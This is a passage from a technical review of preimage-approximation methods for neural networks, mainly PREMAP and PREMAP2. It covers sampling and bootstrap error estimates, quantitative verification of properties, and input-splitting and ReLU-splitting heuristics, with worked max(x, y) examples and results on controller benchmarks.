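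PREMAP reported 100.0 percent coverage on three of the four test problems used to compare it with the verifier α,β-CROWN. For two of them, α,β-CROWN proved that the preimage fills the whole box. The proof took 3.3 seconds for a narrow range of angular velocities in Cartpole and 3.4 seconds for a digit image whose pixels could vary by 0.026. When the pixels of the digit image could vary by 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" and PREMAP produced two polytopes. With coverage estimated from 10,000 points, these polytopes could miss as much as 0.03 percent of the box.

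In a box with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, that is enough room for many misclassified images. For example, the images in which 20 particular pixels all lie in the upper half of their allowed range make up 1/2²⁰ of the box, or about one millionth, and 10,000 random points would miss all of them 99 percent of the time. An attacker who changes many pixels together looks for this kind of image. The two programs' results are therefore consistent, since the verifier could not rule out even one misclassified image, while PREMAP found that such images are rare if they exist.

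A simple calculation can sometimes turn such an estimate into a proof. The polytope for a region comes from linear lower bounds, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. If the minimum of every lower bound is at least zero, the polytope fills its region, so no sampling is needed. Zhang and colleagues don't report this check. α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of bounds and could not settle the third problem, so PREMAP's two polytopes probably leave small gaps.

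### Keeping enough samples after many splits

The pseudocode for PREMAP draws N new points in each region, but Björklund and colleagues say the original program draws one large set at the start and divides it at every split. If each split divides the points evenly, 10,000 points leave about 10 in each region after ten splits. After four more splits, many regions contain no points.

The total coverage estimate still uses the whole set, but the estimates for individual regions become unreliable. With 10 points in a region, the relative error of its volume estimate is about 32 percent. A region with no sampled preimage points gets an under-approximation priority of zero, so the loop does not select it even if it contains part of the preimage. The program also tunes α on the few remaining points and may fit the polytope to them instead of the preimage. Counting the same points again would then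 overstate the coverage.

PREMAP2 draws 10,000 points at the start and tops up any region that has fewer than 2,000 when the program selects it for splitting. It begins with rejection sampling, which draws points from the input box and keeps those that satisfy the neuron signs of the region. The share that it keeps shrinks exponentially with the number of splits, so PREMAP2 eventually switches to hit-and-run sampling:

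1. Start from a point inside a polytope.
2. Choose a random direction and find where the line through the point leaves the polytope on each side.
3. Move to a uniformly random point on this segment, and repeat.

In the triangle x + y ≤ 1 of the unit square, for example, a horizontal step from (0.2, 0.2) moves to a random point with y = 0.2 and x between 0 and 0.8. Successive points lie close together, so PREMAP2 takes several steps before it records one. The polytope comes from linear bounds on the split neurons and may be larger than the region, so PREMAP2 runs each point through the network and discards it if any split neuron has the wrong sign.

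Resampling also improves volume estimates. An input split produces boxes, whose volumes are known exactly, but a ReLU split produces regions whose volumes PREMAP2 has to estimate. It does this by multiplying the volume of the input box by the share of points that fell on the region's side at each split. With 2,000 points per split, an even split adds a relative error of about 2.2 percent, and ten such splits give a combined error of about 7 percent, compared with 32 percent for the fixed set.

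### Confidence intervals and weighted inputs

Errors from many splits are hard to combine in a formula, so PREMAP2 estimates them by bootstrapping. For each split, it resamples the existing points with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and recalculates the share on each side. It repeats this, for example, 1,000 times, and the spread of the resulting volumes gives a confidence interval. The two sides of a split are not independent, because a point on one side cannot be on the other. PREMAP2 therefore uses the same resampled points for both sides and adds up the volumes of all regions within each repetition before calculating the interval.

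Björklund and colleagues report that 90 percent intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks when they set the minimum to 2,000 points. This agrees with the simple formula, which gives a width of 0.99 percentage points for 10,000 points and 90 percent coverage. They also found that the ordinary estimate fell inside the bootstrap interval at least 90 percent of the time. This is a weak test, because both numbers come from the same samples, and it does not show how often the interval contains the true volume. Bootstrapping also fails when the sample contains no misses, because every resample then has none either and the interval for the coverage has zero width. In that case, the 3/n rule gives a more realistic measure of the uncertainty.

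Uniform sampling gives every input equal weight. PREMAP2 lets the user assign each input a weight w(x) ≥ 0, for example to give likely or dangerous situations more influence. It then replaces each count with a sum of weights. This changes the coverage figure and the priorities, but each polytope remains sound for all the inputs in it.

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. The effective sample size measures this:

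n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With equal weights, n_eff equals the number of points. If 20 of 2,000 points have weight 100 and the others have weight 1, n_eff is 78, and the standard error at 90 percent coverage grows from 0.7 to about 3.4 percentage points. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating an effective size below 1 percent of the actual size as a warning. When they gave more weight to patches that matched the brightness of a dark photograph, the effective size stayed above 30 percent of the actual size. In a fairness experiment, the effective size was about 7 percent for one group, and the estimated volume for that group varied by about 1.5 percentage points between random seeds even though the polytopes were exact.

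### Proving that a property holds for a share of the inputs

Zhang and colleagues call a claim such as "the controller brakes in at least 90 percent of this box" a quantitative property. They write it as (I, O, p), where I is the set of inputs, O is the output region and p is the required fraction. The property holds if the preimage of O covers at least a fraction p of the volume of I.

The algorithm runs the under-approximation loop with p times the volume of I as its target. It returns "True" when the polytopes cover at least that volume. It returns "False" if every neuron has become stable in every region and the polytopes still cover less than the target, because no relaxation error remains and the polytopes are the exact preimage. If it reaches the iteration limit first, it returns "Unknown".

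A verification algorithm is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "True". It is complete if it never returns "Unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "False". Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound with either kind of splitting, and complete with ReLU splitting if the number of iterations is unlimited. ReLU splitting eventually fixes the sign of every neuron, but input splitting may never do so. In the max(x, y) example, some box always contains a piece of the diagonal, however small the boxes become.

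Both proofs also assume exact volumes, and the two published versions of the algorithm differ on this point. The 2024 version computes the exact volume only once the sampled estimate reaches the target, and it returns "True" only if the exact volume also reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues explain there that sampling alone cannot give a sound guarantee. A "True" result is therefore a proof, but a "False" result can be wrong, because the program skips the exact calculation if the estimate is slightly too low when the last neuron becomes stable. Adding the exact calculation at that step would fix this.

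The pseudocode in the 2025 version drops the exact volume calculation and returns "True" as soon as the estimate reaches the target. The soundness proof in the appendix still refers to the exact volume. A program that follows the pseudocode therefore gives a statistical result, whether or not it returns "True", rather than the guarantee it would give by following the proof.

The two versions report these examples:

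| Situation | Required share | Share reached | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: the network assigns points in lot 1 to lot 1 | 95% | 95.2% | 0.9 s | exact |
| VCAS: "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 90% | 90.8% | 5.6 s | exact |
| Cartpole: push left when the cart is to the right and moving right | 90% | 90.0% | 12.1 s | not stated |
| Lunarlander: fire the main engine during a rapid descent | 90% | 90.0% | 429.5 s | not stated |

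The first two results are proofs. The last two appear only in the 2025 version, and their shares equal the required 90 percent after rounding. If those shares come from 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the polytopes could easily fill slightly less than 90 percent.

A statistical estimate of the share of inputs that satisfy the condition does not require a preimage approximation. Anyone can draw 10,000 inputs, run the network on them and count how many satisfy it. This takes far less computation than building polytopes, and it estimates the true share instead of a lower bound. Polytopes strengthen the claim about the share only if the program computes their volume exactly, which is realistic for tasks with a few input variables but not for images. Polytopes also identify specific inputs for which the condition is certain to hold.

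An over-approximation could make it faster to reach "False". If it fills less than a share p of I, so does the preimage, and the property fails. Neither version of the algorithm uses this. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does use both safe and unsafe sets. Its method searches for sets of safe inputs and sets of unsafe ones, given a probability distribution over the inputs. Together these sets give a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe.

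### Accepting probabilistic guarantees for the regions too

Because computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, Marzari and colleagues do not require certainty that the regions themselves satisfy the output condition. Their method, RF-ProVe (Random Forest Property Verifier), uses an ensemble of randomized decision trees to propose regions where the network seems to satisfy the condition, then samples more points in those regions to refine them. Its two main settings are the number of points used for training and the number used to check the regions.

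The method offers statistical guarantees on coverage and on purity, which is the share of a region that satisfies the condition. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 random points in a region all satisfy the condition, the region is at least 99.9 percent pure with 95 percent confidence. Making the same claim about 100 regions at once takes about 7,600 points in each, because the chance of a mistake in any one region must be smaller. Such guarantees are attractive because the number of points needed does not depend on the size of the network or its number of inputs, whereas linear relaxation becomes looser as unstable neurons accumulate.

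A region from RF-ProVe may contain inputs that violate the condition, whereas PREMAP's under-approximation contains none, even when its coverage figure is wrong. RF-ProVe is therefore suitable for finding regions where a network mostly satisfies the condition, but not for certifying that every input in a region does. RF-ProVe's regions are boxes, so a user who needs certainty could run PREMAP's bounding step on each one and keep only the inputs for which the bounds prove the condition.

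## Cutting the input box

After the priority rule selects a region, an input split requires choosing which coordinate to cut and where to cut it. PREMAP always cuts at the midpoint, so it only has to choose the coordinate.

### Why the pieces are disjoint

A cut at x = 1/2 adds the inequality x ≤ 1/2 to one part and x ≥ 1/2 to the other. Both are linear constraints on the inputs, so the solver can add them directly to the two polytopes. The polytopes can then overlap only along the cut, which has no volume. Zhang and colleagues show this on the parking task, where a cut at x₂ = 0.5 adds the constraints x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0.

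The polytopes also stay simple as the tree gets deeper, because a later cut on the same coordinate replaces an old limit with a tighter one. With d inputs and K output constraints, a polytope never needs more than 2d + K inequalities. For the Dubinsrejoin controller, which has eight inputs and six output constraints, the maximum is 22.

### Three rules for choosing the coordinate

The longest-edge rule cuts the coordinate with the widest range. It needs no bounding, so the choice takes almost no time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) shows that repeated cuts by this rule eventually reach every coordinate, so every edge eventually becomes short. But the rule doesn't take the network into account, and its choices depend on the units of the inputs. In the VCAS collision-avoidance task, relative altitude runs from −8,000 to 8,000 and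 the next-widest input from −100 to 100. Without rescaling, the rule would cut altitude seven times before it cut any other input. Rescaling the inputs to a common range avoids this, but the rule still doesn't account for which inputs matter.

Under the volume rule, the solver tries a cut along every coordinate, bounds both halves, and adds up the estimated volumes of the two polytopes. It keeps the cut with the largest total, or the smallest for an over-approximation. The 2024 version of PREMAP used this rule. It resembles the "smart branching" of *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which also bounds both halves for every coordinate but compares the cuts by the lower bound of the worse half. Comparing by the worse half suits a verifier because it has to prove the property in both halves, whereas a preimage solver can accept a half that contributes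 nothing if the other half gains enough.

The 2025 version smooths the volume rule. It scores sampled points with the sigmoid σ instead of a yes-or-no test, as PREMAP does when it tunes α. For an under-approximation, the score of a coordinate is proportional to

Σ σ(min L₁, …, L_K on the left) + Σ σ(min L₁, …, L_K on the right),

where the sums run over sampled points and the L's are the lower bounds computed for each half. For an over-approximation, the solver uses the upper bounds and looks for the smallest sum.

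### When no cut adds any volume

The unsmoothed volume rule fails when the under-approximation is empty and would stay empty after any single cut, because every coordinate then scores zero. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often in early iterations, when the bounds are loosest.

A variant of the max(x, y) network shows the problem. Let the output region be f ≤ 1/4, and add a third input w, between 0 and 2, that the network ignores. Before any cut, the upper bound on f is (x + y + 1)/2, which is at least 1/2, so the under-approximation is empty. A cut at x = 1/2 lowers the bound to (x + 2y + 1)/3 on the left and (2x + y + 1)/3 on the right. Both are at least 1/3 everywhere, so both polytopes are empty. By symmetry, a cut at y = 1/2 also gives two empty polytopes, and a cut on w leaves the original bound unchanged.

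The volume rule therefore scores all three coordinates at zero. If the program breaks ties by taking the first coordinate in its list, and that is w, it will cut w forever without making progress. The longest-edge rule also starts with w, but it moves on to x and y once w is no longer the widest.

The smoothed rule avoids the useless cut on w. The sigmoid's average over the box is about 0.350 after a cut on x or y and 0.322 after a cut on w. None of these cuts puts a point inside a polytope, but cutting on x or y moves the bounds closer to doing so, which raises the smoothed score. Over-approximations have a similar problem when the polytope would still fill its whole box after any single cut.

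### What the better choices cost

With d inputs, the volume rule and its smoothed version bound 2d candidate halves to keep two. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues compared the unsmoothed volume rule with the longest-edge rule on under-approximations:

| Task | Longest edge: polytopes, time | Volume rule: polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4, 1.0 s | 4, 0.7 s |
| VCAS | 72, 30.8 s | 13, 13.6 s |
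| Cartpole | 34, 12.3 s | 32, 17.2 s |
| Lunarlander | 238, 119.7 s | 130, 154.9 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 105, 65.9 s | 83, 112.0 s |
| Average | 91, 45.9 s | 52, 59.7 s |

The volume rule needed 42 percent fewer polytopes on average but 30 percent more time. VCAS was the only case where it clearly saved enough cuts to make up for the extra bounding. On the three controllers, it took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long per polytope, even though it bounds four times as many halves on Cartpole and eight times as many on the other two. The time increases less than the number of halves because the program bounds the candidates in parallel.

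Smoothing changes this balance because it improves the choice without adding candidates. Zhang and colleagues compared the volume rule with and without smoothing on the controllers. For under-approximations, smoothing reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6 percent and the time by 51.0 percent on average. The largest reductions were on Lunarlander, at 80.8 percent for polytopes and 81.2 percent for time. For over-approximations, smoothing reduced the number of polytopes by 50.8 percent and the time by 49.6 percent on average.

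They did not test the smoothed rule against the longest-edge rule. In the 2024 test, the three controllers took 198 seconds in total with the longest-edge rule and 284 seconds with the volume rule. If smoothing halved the volume rule's time, the smoothed rule would take about 140 seconds, so it would be faster than the longest-edge rule as well as use fewer polytopes. This is only a rough projection, because the two papers use different input boxes.

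The advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. For a 784-pixel digit image, each greedy choice requires bounding 1,568 halves, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the intermediate results can easily exceed a GPU's memory. It takes less computation to estimate the benefit of a cut without bounding the halves, as Albool and Shoukry do in BernBRS, their solver for polynomial activations. They calculate what share of each neuron's interval width comes from each input, then use it to predict how much a cut would shrink the neuron's relaxation error. In the max(x, y) example, x accounts for half the width of y − x, so halving the range of x should reduce that width by a quarter, and it does, from 2 to 1.5. The rest of their formula would need adjusting for ReLUs, because it assumes that the error shrinks with the square of the width, whereas a ReLU's error shrinks only in proportion to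 the width.

Work on related problems also suggests that no single rule is best everywhere. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier, recommends smart branching over longest-edge cuts in practice but notes that it doesn't always help. Li and colleagues, who compute safe and unsafe sets for probabilistic verification, got their best result on a five-input collision-avoidance task by starting with longest-edge cuts and later switching to a measure that follows the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. On a nine-input rocket-landing task, the longest-edge phase helped little, and they did better using the boundary measure from the start. Longest-edge cuts also keep regions from becoming long and thin, which matters for their method because its enclosures are looser on such regions.

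### The example, cut by cut

For the original max(x, y) network, the preimage of the output region f ≤ 1/2 is the square [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2]. A cut at x = 1/2 raises the under-approximation's coverage from zero to 25 percent. The volume rule ranks a cut at y = 1/2 equally, since it gains the same area.

Cutting the left half at y = 1/2 puts the preimage in its own box. In that box, y − x lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the upper bound on f is (x + y)/2 + 1/4, and the polytope is the triangle x + y ≤ 1/2. Coverage is now 50 percent, even though the whole box belongs to the preimage.

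Three more cuts divide this square into four quarters:

- In the lower-right quarter, y never exceeds x, so the neuron is stable and the polytope fills the quarter.
- In the upper-left quarter, y is never below x, and the polytope again fills the quarter.
- In the lower-left quarter, the neuron is still unstable, but f is far enough below 1/2 that the loose bound does no harm.
- In the upper-right quarter, the polytope is the triangle x + y ≤ 3/4, which fills only half of it.

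Coverage is now 87.5 percent, and the entire shortfall is in the upper-right quarter. That quarter is a half-scale copy of the previous square, with the same corner at (1/2, 1/2). Quartering it leaves another copy at a quarter of that square's scale. Each round of three cuts therefore removes three quarters of the shortfall, so coverage rises to 96.9 percent after eight cuts and 99.2 percent after eleven, but never reaches 100 percent.

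PREMAP would not make the cuts in quite this order. Suppose it has cut the square [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2] at x = 1/4 and then cut the right part at y = 1/4. Coverage is 81.3 percent. The left strip is missing an area of 1/64 and the upper-right quarter is missing 1/32, so the priority rule selects the quarter. But one cut there recovers only 3/256, while one cut through the strip would recover the full 1/64, or 4/256.

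The over-approximation needs only one cut, at x = 1/2. Its bound is (1 − α)x + αy ≤ 1/2, and the solver can use a different α on each side of the cut. On the left, α = 1 gives y ≤ 1/2, which together with the box's limit x ≤ 1/2 is exactly the preimage. On the right, α = 0 gives x ≤ 1/2, which leaves only the edge at x = 1/2. That edge has no area, so coverage falls from 2 to 1. PREMAP's smoothed objective leads to the same values of α.

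The result is exact only because the midpoint falls on the preimage's border. With f ≤ 0.4 instead, the same cut leaves the rectangle x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 0.4 around a preimage of side 0.4, and the coverage is 1.25.

### Results on controllers

Zhang and colleagues ran PREMAP with smoothed input splitting on the three controllers, with target coverages of 0.75 and 1.25. For each controller, they widened the range of one input in three steps and kept the others fixed. That input was the pole's angular velocity for Cartpole, the vertical velocity for Lunarlander, and one coordinate of the trailing aircraft for Dubinsrejoin.

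| Controller and range | Under: coverage, polytopes, time | Over: coverage, polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, −2 to −1 | 0.766, 25, 13.3 s | 1.213, 1, 2.1 s |
| Cartpole, −2 to −0.5 | 0.750, 42, 19.7 s | 1.242, 8, 5.8 s |
| Cartpole, −2 to 0 | 0.755, 66, 30.6 s | 1.246, 22, 11.5 s |
| Lunarlander, narrow | 0.754, 18, 14.5 s | 1.068, 1, 2.4 s |
| Lunarlander, medium | 0.751, 67, 48.5 s | 1.246, 23, 19.2 s |
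| Lunarlander, wide | 0.751, 97, 76.2 s | 1.249, 90, 72.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.751, 211, 182.8 s | 1.242, 20, 18.7 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.750, 409, 323.8 s | 1.241, 23, 24.8 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.750, 677, 589.9 s | 1.244, 43, 41.5 s |

Every run reached its target. For under-approximations, the time per polytope hardly changed as the range grew, staying at about 0.5 seconds on Cartpole, 0.8 on Lunarlander and 0.8 to 0.9 on Dubinsrejoin. The total time therefore depends mainly on how many cuts the solver makes.

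Zhang and colleagues say that the number of polytopes and the time needed for under-approximations grow roughly linearly with the size of the input region. The Dubinsrejoin results fit this well, since tripling the range multiplied the number of polytopes by 3.2. But only one side of the box grew in these tests. If the number of polytopes is proportional to the volume of the box, doubling all eight sides would multiply it by 256. The earlier Cartpole results also suggest that the number grows with volume. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues let the cart's position vary from 0 to 1 and needed 8, 17 and 32 polytopes for the same three ranges of angular velocity. In the 2025 version, they let the position vary from −1 to 1 and needed two to three times as many, despite using a better splitting rule.

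Raising the target coverage also requires many more polytopes on some tasks. When Zhang and colleagues moved the target towards 1, the number of polytopes rose roughly linearly on Cartpole, which has one output constraint. On Dubinsrejoin, the number rose steeply as the target neared 1, and they attribute this to the larger network and the number of output constraints.

The number of inputs probably contributes too. In the max(x, y) example, each round leaves one troublesome box, because the preimage's border crosses the neuron's switching line at a single point. With d inputs, the border and a neuron's switching surface typically meet in a set of dimension d − 2. Covering that set takes about 1/sᵈ⁻² boxes of side s, each missing a volume proportional to sᵈ, so the total shortfall is proportional to s². Halving s cuts the shortfall to a quarter but multiplies the number of these boxes by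 2ᵈ⁻². That factor is 1 in the example, 4 for Cartpole's four inputs and 64 for Dubinsrejoin's eight. The number of boxes may grow more slowly in practice, since real networks often depend only weakly on some inputs.

### Why under-approximations usually need more pieces

The under-approximation needed more polytopes than the over-approximation in all nine rows of the table, though the difference was small on the wide Lunarlander range. The earlier comparison with INVPROP lists fewer polytopes for Lunarlander's under-approximation (12) than for its over-approximation (90), but that comparison doesn't always use the same input box for both. Its Cartpole figures match the range from −2 to −1 for the under-approximation and from −2 to −0.5 for the over-approximation.

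Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sides of each box. An over-approximation may extend beyond the preimage, but the sides of the box remove some of the excess, and each cut adds a new side that can remove more. An under-approximation must lie inside both the box and the preimage, so the sides of the box don't improve it, and the linear bounds alone have to follow the preimage's border.

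The max(x, y) example supports this, since the over-approximation becomes exact only because the cut adds the limit x ≤ 1/2. But another cause in this example is that the over-approximation of f ≤ 1/2 uses the lower line of the ReLU relaxation, whose slope the solver can adjust, while the under-approximation uses the upper line, which is fixed.

Reversing the output region to f ≥ 1/2 swaps the two lines, which gives the under-approximation the advantage. The preimage is now the L-shaped rest of the square, with area 3/4. One cut at x = 1/2 makes the under-approximation exact, with α = 1 on the left and α = 0 on the right. The over-approximation starts as the whole square, with coverage 1.33. Its coverage improves to 1.25 after one cut, 1.17 after two and 1.04 after five, but it never becomes exact. In larger networks, weights of both signs mix the two lines in every bound, so this effect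 may favour either kind of approximation.

The targets also matter because the input box is itself an over-approximation. If the preimage fills at least 80 percent of the box, coverage is at most 1.25 before the solver starts. Björklund and colleagues observe that this makes many over-approximations trivial on image tasks, where most changes to a few pixels leave the classification unchanged. An under-approximation may have to start from nothing, however large the preimage is.

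A small preimage has the opposite effect. If it fills a tenth of the box, the box has coverage 10, and the solver has to remove a lot of volume. This may explain why one polytope was enough on average for the over-approximation on VCAS, but Zhang and colleagues needed 191 polytopes and 107.8 seconds for another of the system's nine advisories on one of the networks. They don't report how much of the box that preimage fills.

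Under-approximation is also slower than over-approximation when the solver splits on neurons. These splits add no new sides to the box, so the trimming effect of input cuts cannot fully explain the difference. With ReLU splitting, Björklund and colleagues found that PREMAP2 took 30.0 seconds for Lunarlander's under-approximation and 1.6 seconds for its over-approximation. On Dubinsrejoin, the over-approximation took 2.1 seconds, while the under-approximation had reached only 46.5 percent coverage after ten minutes.

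## Splitting on a neuron

Splitting on a ReLU neuron immediately removes that neuron's relaxation error, because its output is exactly z on the side where its pre-activation z is at least zero and exactly 0 on the other side. An input cut reduces relaxation error indirectly, by narrowing the inputs until some pre-activations stop changing sign.

In the max(x, y) example with f ≤ 1/2, one split on y − x leaves f = y on one side and f = x on the other. The solver then obtains the two triangles that make up the exact preimage, so the under-approximation and over-approximation both have 100 percent coverage. With input splitting, the under-approximation reached only 99.2 percent after eleven cuts.

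The split works this well because the network has only one unstable neuron. In a deeper network, other neurons stay unstable, and the gain depends on how fully the solver uses the new sign constraint. The 2024 version of PREMAP used the constraint only to represent the split neuron exactly. The 2025 version also uses it when bounding the output, and PREMAP2 uses it to tighten the limits of other neurons.

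### What each use of the sign adds

A network with one input and two layers shows the difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(z), where z = ReLU(x) − 1/2 and x lies between −1 and 1.

Let the output region be f ≤ 5/8. For x ≤ 1/2, z is at most zero and f = ReLU(x) ≤ 1/2, so the condition holds. For x > 1/2, f = 2x − 1/2, so the condition holds until x = 9/16. The preimage is therefore the interval from −1 to 9/16.

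Before any split, both neurons are unstable. The upper line for the first is (x + 1)/2. The second has limits −1/2 and 1/2, so its upper line is (z + 1/2)/2, which equals ReLU(x)/2. Together, the two lines give f ≤ 3(x + 1)/4, so the under-approximation is x ≤ −1/6, with coverage 0.53.

We now split on z. On the side where z ≤ 0, the second term of f disappears, the bound becomes f ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the polytope is x ≤ 1/4. On the side where z ≥ 0, f = 2 ReLU(x) − 1/2 and the bound is f ≤ x + 1/2. This bound guarantees the condition only for x ≤ 1/8, but every input on this side is at least 1/2, so the polytope is empty. Coverage rises to 0.80. The remaining error comes from the first neuron, which is still unstable.

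| Use of the sign constraint | Covered where z ≤ 0 | Covered where z ≥ 0 | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split neuron made exact | −1 to 1/4 | nothing | 0.80 |
| Also added to the output bound | −1 to 1/2 | nothing | 0.96 |
| Also used to tighten other limits | −1 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 9/16 | 1.00 |

### Multipliers for the output bound

After a split, ordinary bound propagation uses the exact function for the split neuron but otherwise ignores that z has a fixed sign. Verification programs had commonly relied on slow linear-programming solvers to handle these sign constraints. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) addressed this problem for verification, and Zhang and colleagues adapted its method to preimage approximation.

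The method resembles INVPROP's treatment of the output constraint. Suppose the solver wants a lower bound on g, the function that must be at least zero, on the side where z ≤ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the product βz is zero or negative there, so

g(x) ≥ g(x) + βz(x).

Any lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore also a lower bound on g. On the side where z ≥ 0, the solver subtracts βz instead. For an upper bound on g, it reverses the sign in both cases.

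PREMAP adds the term when the backward pass reaches the layer that contains z, then continues towards the input as usual. Each output constraint has its own multiplier β for every split neuron, and PREMAP tunes these multipliers together with the slopes α to increase the smoothed volume. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time. Setting all the multipliers to zero gives the ordinary bound.

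In the two-layer example, g = 5/8 − ReLU(x) on the side where z ≤ 0. Adding βz with β = 1/2 gives 3/8 − ReLU(x)/2, which halves the weight of the term that has to be relaxed. Replacing ReLU(x) with its upper line then gives the bound 1/8 − x/4. This is at least zero up to x = 1/2, so the polytope covers the whole side. On the other side, subtracting βz would increase the weight of ReLU(x) and make the bound worse, so the best multiplier there is zero.

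Throughout the region, the term βz lowers the function being bounded. It can enlarge a polytope only if it also cancels enough relaxation error in earlier layers to outweigh this loss. A first-layer neuron has no earlier layers, and its z is an exact linear function of the inputs, so its multiplier cannot enlarge the polytope.

A verifier minimises its bound over the whole box, so it can still benefit from a multiplier in the first layer. For example, suppose it must prove that g = y − x is nonnegative on the half of the unit square where y ≥ x. The minimum of g over the whole square is −1, at the corner (1, 0), which is outside this region. Subtracting β(y − x) with β = 1 raises the minimum to 0, which proves that g ≥ 0 on the region. A preimage polytope already includes the constraint y ≥ x, so the multiplier doesn't improve it.

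### Tighter limits for the other neurons

A sign constraint shrinks the set of inputs, which may narrow the ranges of other neurons' pre-activations. The most direct way to find the new ranges is to solve two linear programs for each neuron, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. A network with 500 ReLU neurons would require 1,000 linear programs for every new region. Zhang and colleagues introduced the multipliers to avoid this computation.

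PREMAP2 uses a faster method, which sends the constraint backwards through the network:

1. Bound z below and above by linear functions of the inputs.
2. Combine one of these bounds with the sign of z. If z < 0 and z is at least A·x + b, then A·x + b < 0.
3. For each input, set all the others to the limits that make this inequality easiest to satisfy, and solve for the remaining one.
4. Do the same for the pre-activations of every earlier layer, in place of the inputs.
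5. Recompute the limits of the later layers.

In the third step, let c be the smallest possible sum of the other inputs' terms. If Aⱼ is positive, the new upper limit for xⱼ is −(b + c)/Aⱼ, if this is lower than the old one. If Aⱼ is negative, the same expression is a new lower limit. When z ≥ 0, PREMAP2 uses the upper bound on z and the largest sum instead. Dividing by a coefficient close to zero can cause numerical errors, so the program loosens the limits slightly in that case.

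In the two-layer example, the lower line with α = 1 gives z ≥ x − 1/2. On the side where z < 0, this means x < 1/2, so the input box shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1/2]. On the side where z ≥ 0, the upper line z ≤ x/2 means x ≥ 0, so the box shrinks to [0, 1]. On this box the first neuron is always active, so f is exactly 2x − 1/2. The solver recovers the interval from 1/2 to 9/16, which it could not cover before.

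With more inputs, splitting on a neuron often leaves the box unchanged. Splitting the unit square on the sign of y − x gives two triangles, and the smallest box around each is still the whole square. The same happens with a neuron that adds up two or more inputs between 0 and 1 and subtracts d/2, where d is the number of inputs. Its split divides the box into equal halves, but each half still touches every side of the box, so reverse propagation tightens none of the input limits.

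*Clip-and-Verify* uses the same formula for the box, but can also tighten another neuron's limits directly. To find a lower limit for a linear function under one constraint, it adds a multiple of the constraint to the function and minimises the sum over the box. This is the multiplier method applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output. The best multiplier is always either zero or a value that makes one coefficient of the sum zero, so the program can find it by sorting these values instead of running gradient descent.

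For example, suppose the max(x, y) network had another neuron with pre-activation y − x/2. On the unit square this ranges from −1/2 to 1, so the neuron is unstable. On the side where y ≥ x, the program can add β(x − y) to the pre-activation, with β ≥ 0, and this term is never positive there. With β = 1/2 the sum is y/2, whose minimum over the square is 0. The neuron is therefore stable on this side. The bounds from the box alone would not be enough to show this.

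### Choosing which neuron to split

Verifiers usually choose the neuron that promises the largest improvement in the worst output. Because a preimage solver needs volume instead, Zhang and colleagues have PREMAP choose the neuron that divides the region most evenly. It runs the network on the sampled points and gives each unstable neuron the score

balance = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of points with z ≥ 0. The score is 1 for an even split, 0.6 for a 30–70 split and 0 when all the points fall on one side. Computing it takes only one pass through the network.

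A neuron may divide the region in half but barely affect the output, in which case removing its relaxation error does little to improve the bound. Björklund and colleagues therefore replaced balance with four scores that estimate how much error a split would remove.

Three of these scores look at the inputs where z is negative. Before the split, the linear bound on g contains a term Az for the neuron, where A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound. After the split, the neuron returns 0 on the negative side, so its output no longer depends on z. The size of Az on that side is thus a rough measure of the error that the split removes. With l and u again standing for the neuron's limits, the scores are:

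- **extra**, the average of |Az| over the sampled points where z is negative;
- **area**, |A|l², which is twice the area between the line Az and zero over the negative range;
- **under**, |Al|, the largest value of |Az| in that range;
- **gap**, −lu/(u − l), the height of the relaxation's upper line at z = 0.

PREMAP2 sums the first three scores over all the output constraints. It takes A from the lower bound on g for an under-approximation and from the upper bound for an over-approximation. It then divides each score by its highest value across neurons and computes a weighted sum.

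Suppose neuron P has limits −2 and 1 and coefficient 0.5, and 20 percent of the points fall on its negative side. Neuron Q has limits −1 and 1 and coefficient 0.2, and half of the points fall on each side. For each neuron, the points on the negative side have an average z of −0.5.

| Score | Weight | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| area | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
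| under | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| gap | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum after scaling | | 2.50 | 0.76 |

PREMAP would split on Q, which has a balance of 1, compared with 0.4 for P. PREMAP2 would split on P because P contributes more error to the bound.

Björklund and colleagues chose the scores by comparing twelve candidates. They ran the solver on random images with random patches, giving the scores random weights, and then fitted a statistical model to predict the results for other combinations. Balance and −l, a score from earlier verifiers, were among the worst candidates. Runs that used balance tended to take longer.

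The exact weights matter less than the choice of scores. For under-approximations, the best combination of two scores had a predicted performance of 0.863, the best of three 0.890 and the best of four 0.886, with uncertainties of about 0.01. The final weights are a compromise between the two kinds of approximation. For over-approximations alone, they came second among the combinations of four scores, at 0.697 against 0.699 for the best. For under-approximations, the best combination of four gave the largest weight to area rather than extra.

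### When all the points fall on one side

Sometimes all the sampled points lie on the same side of the chosen neuron. The other side may be empty, with bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be so small that the sample missed it. By the 3/n rule, a side that contains none of 2,000 points probably makes up less than 0.15 percent of the region.
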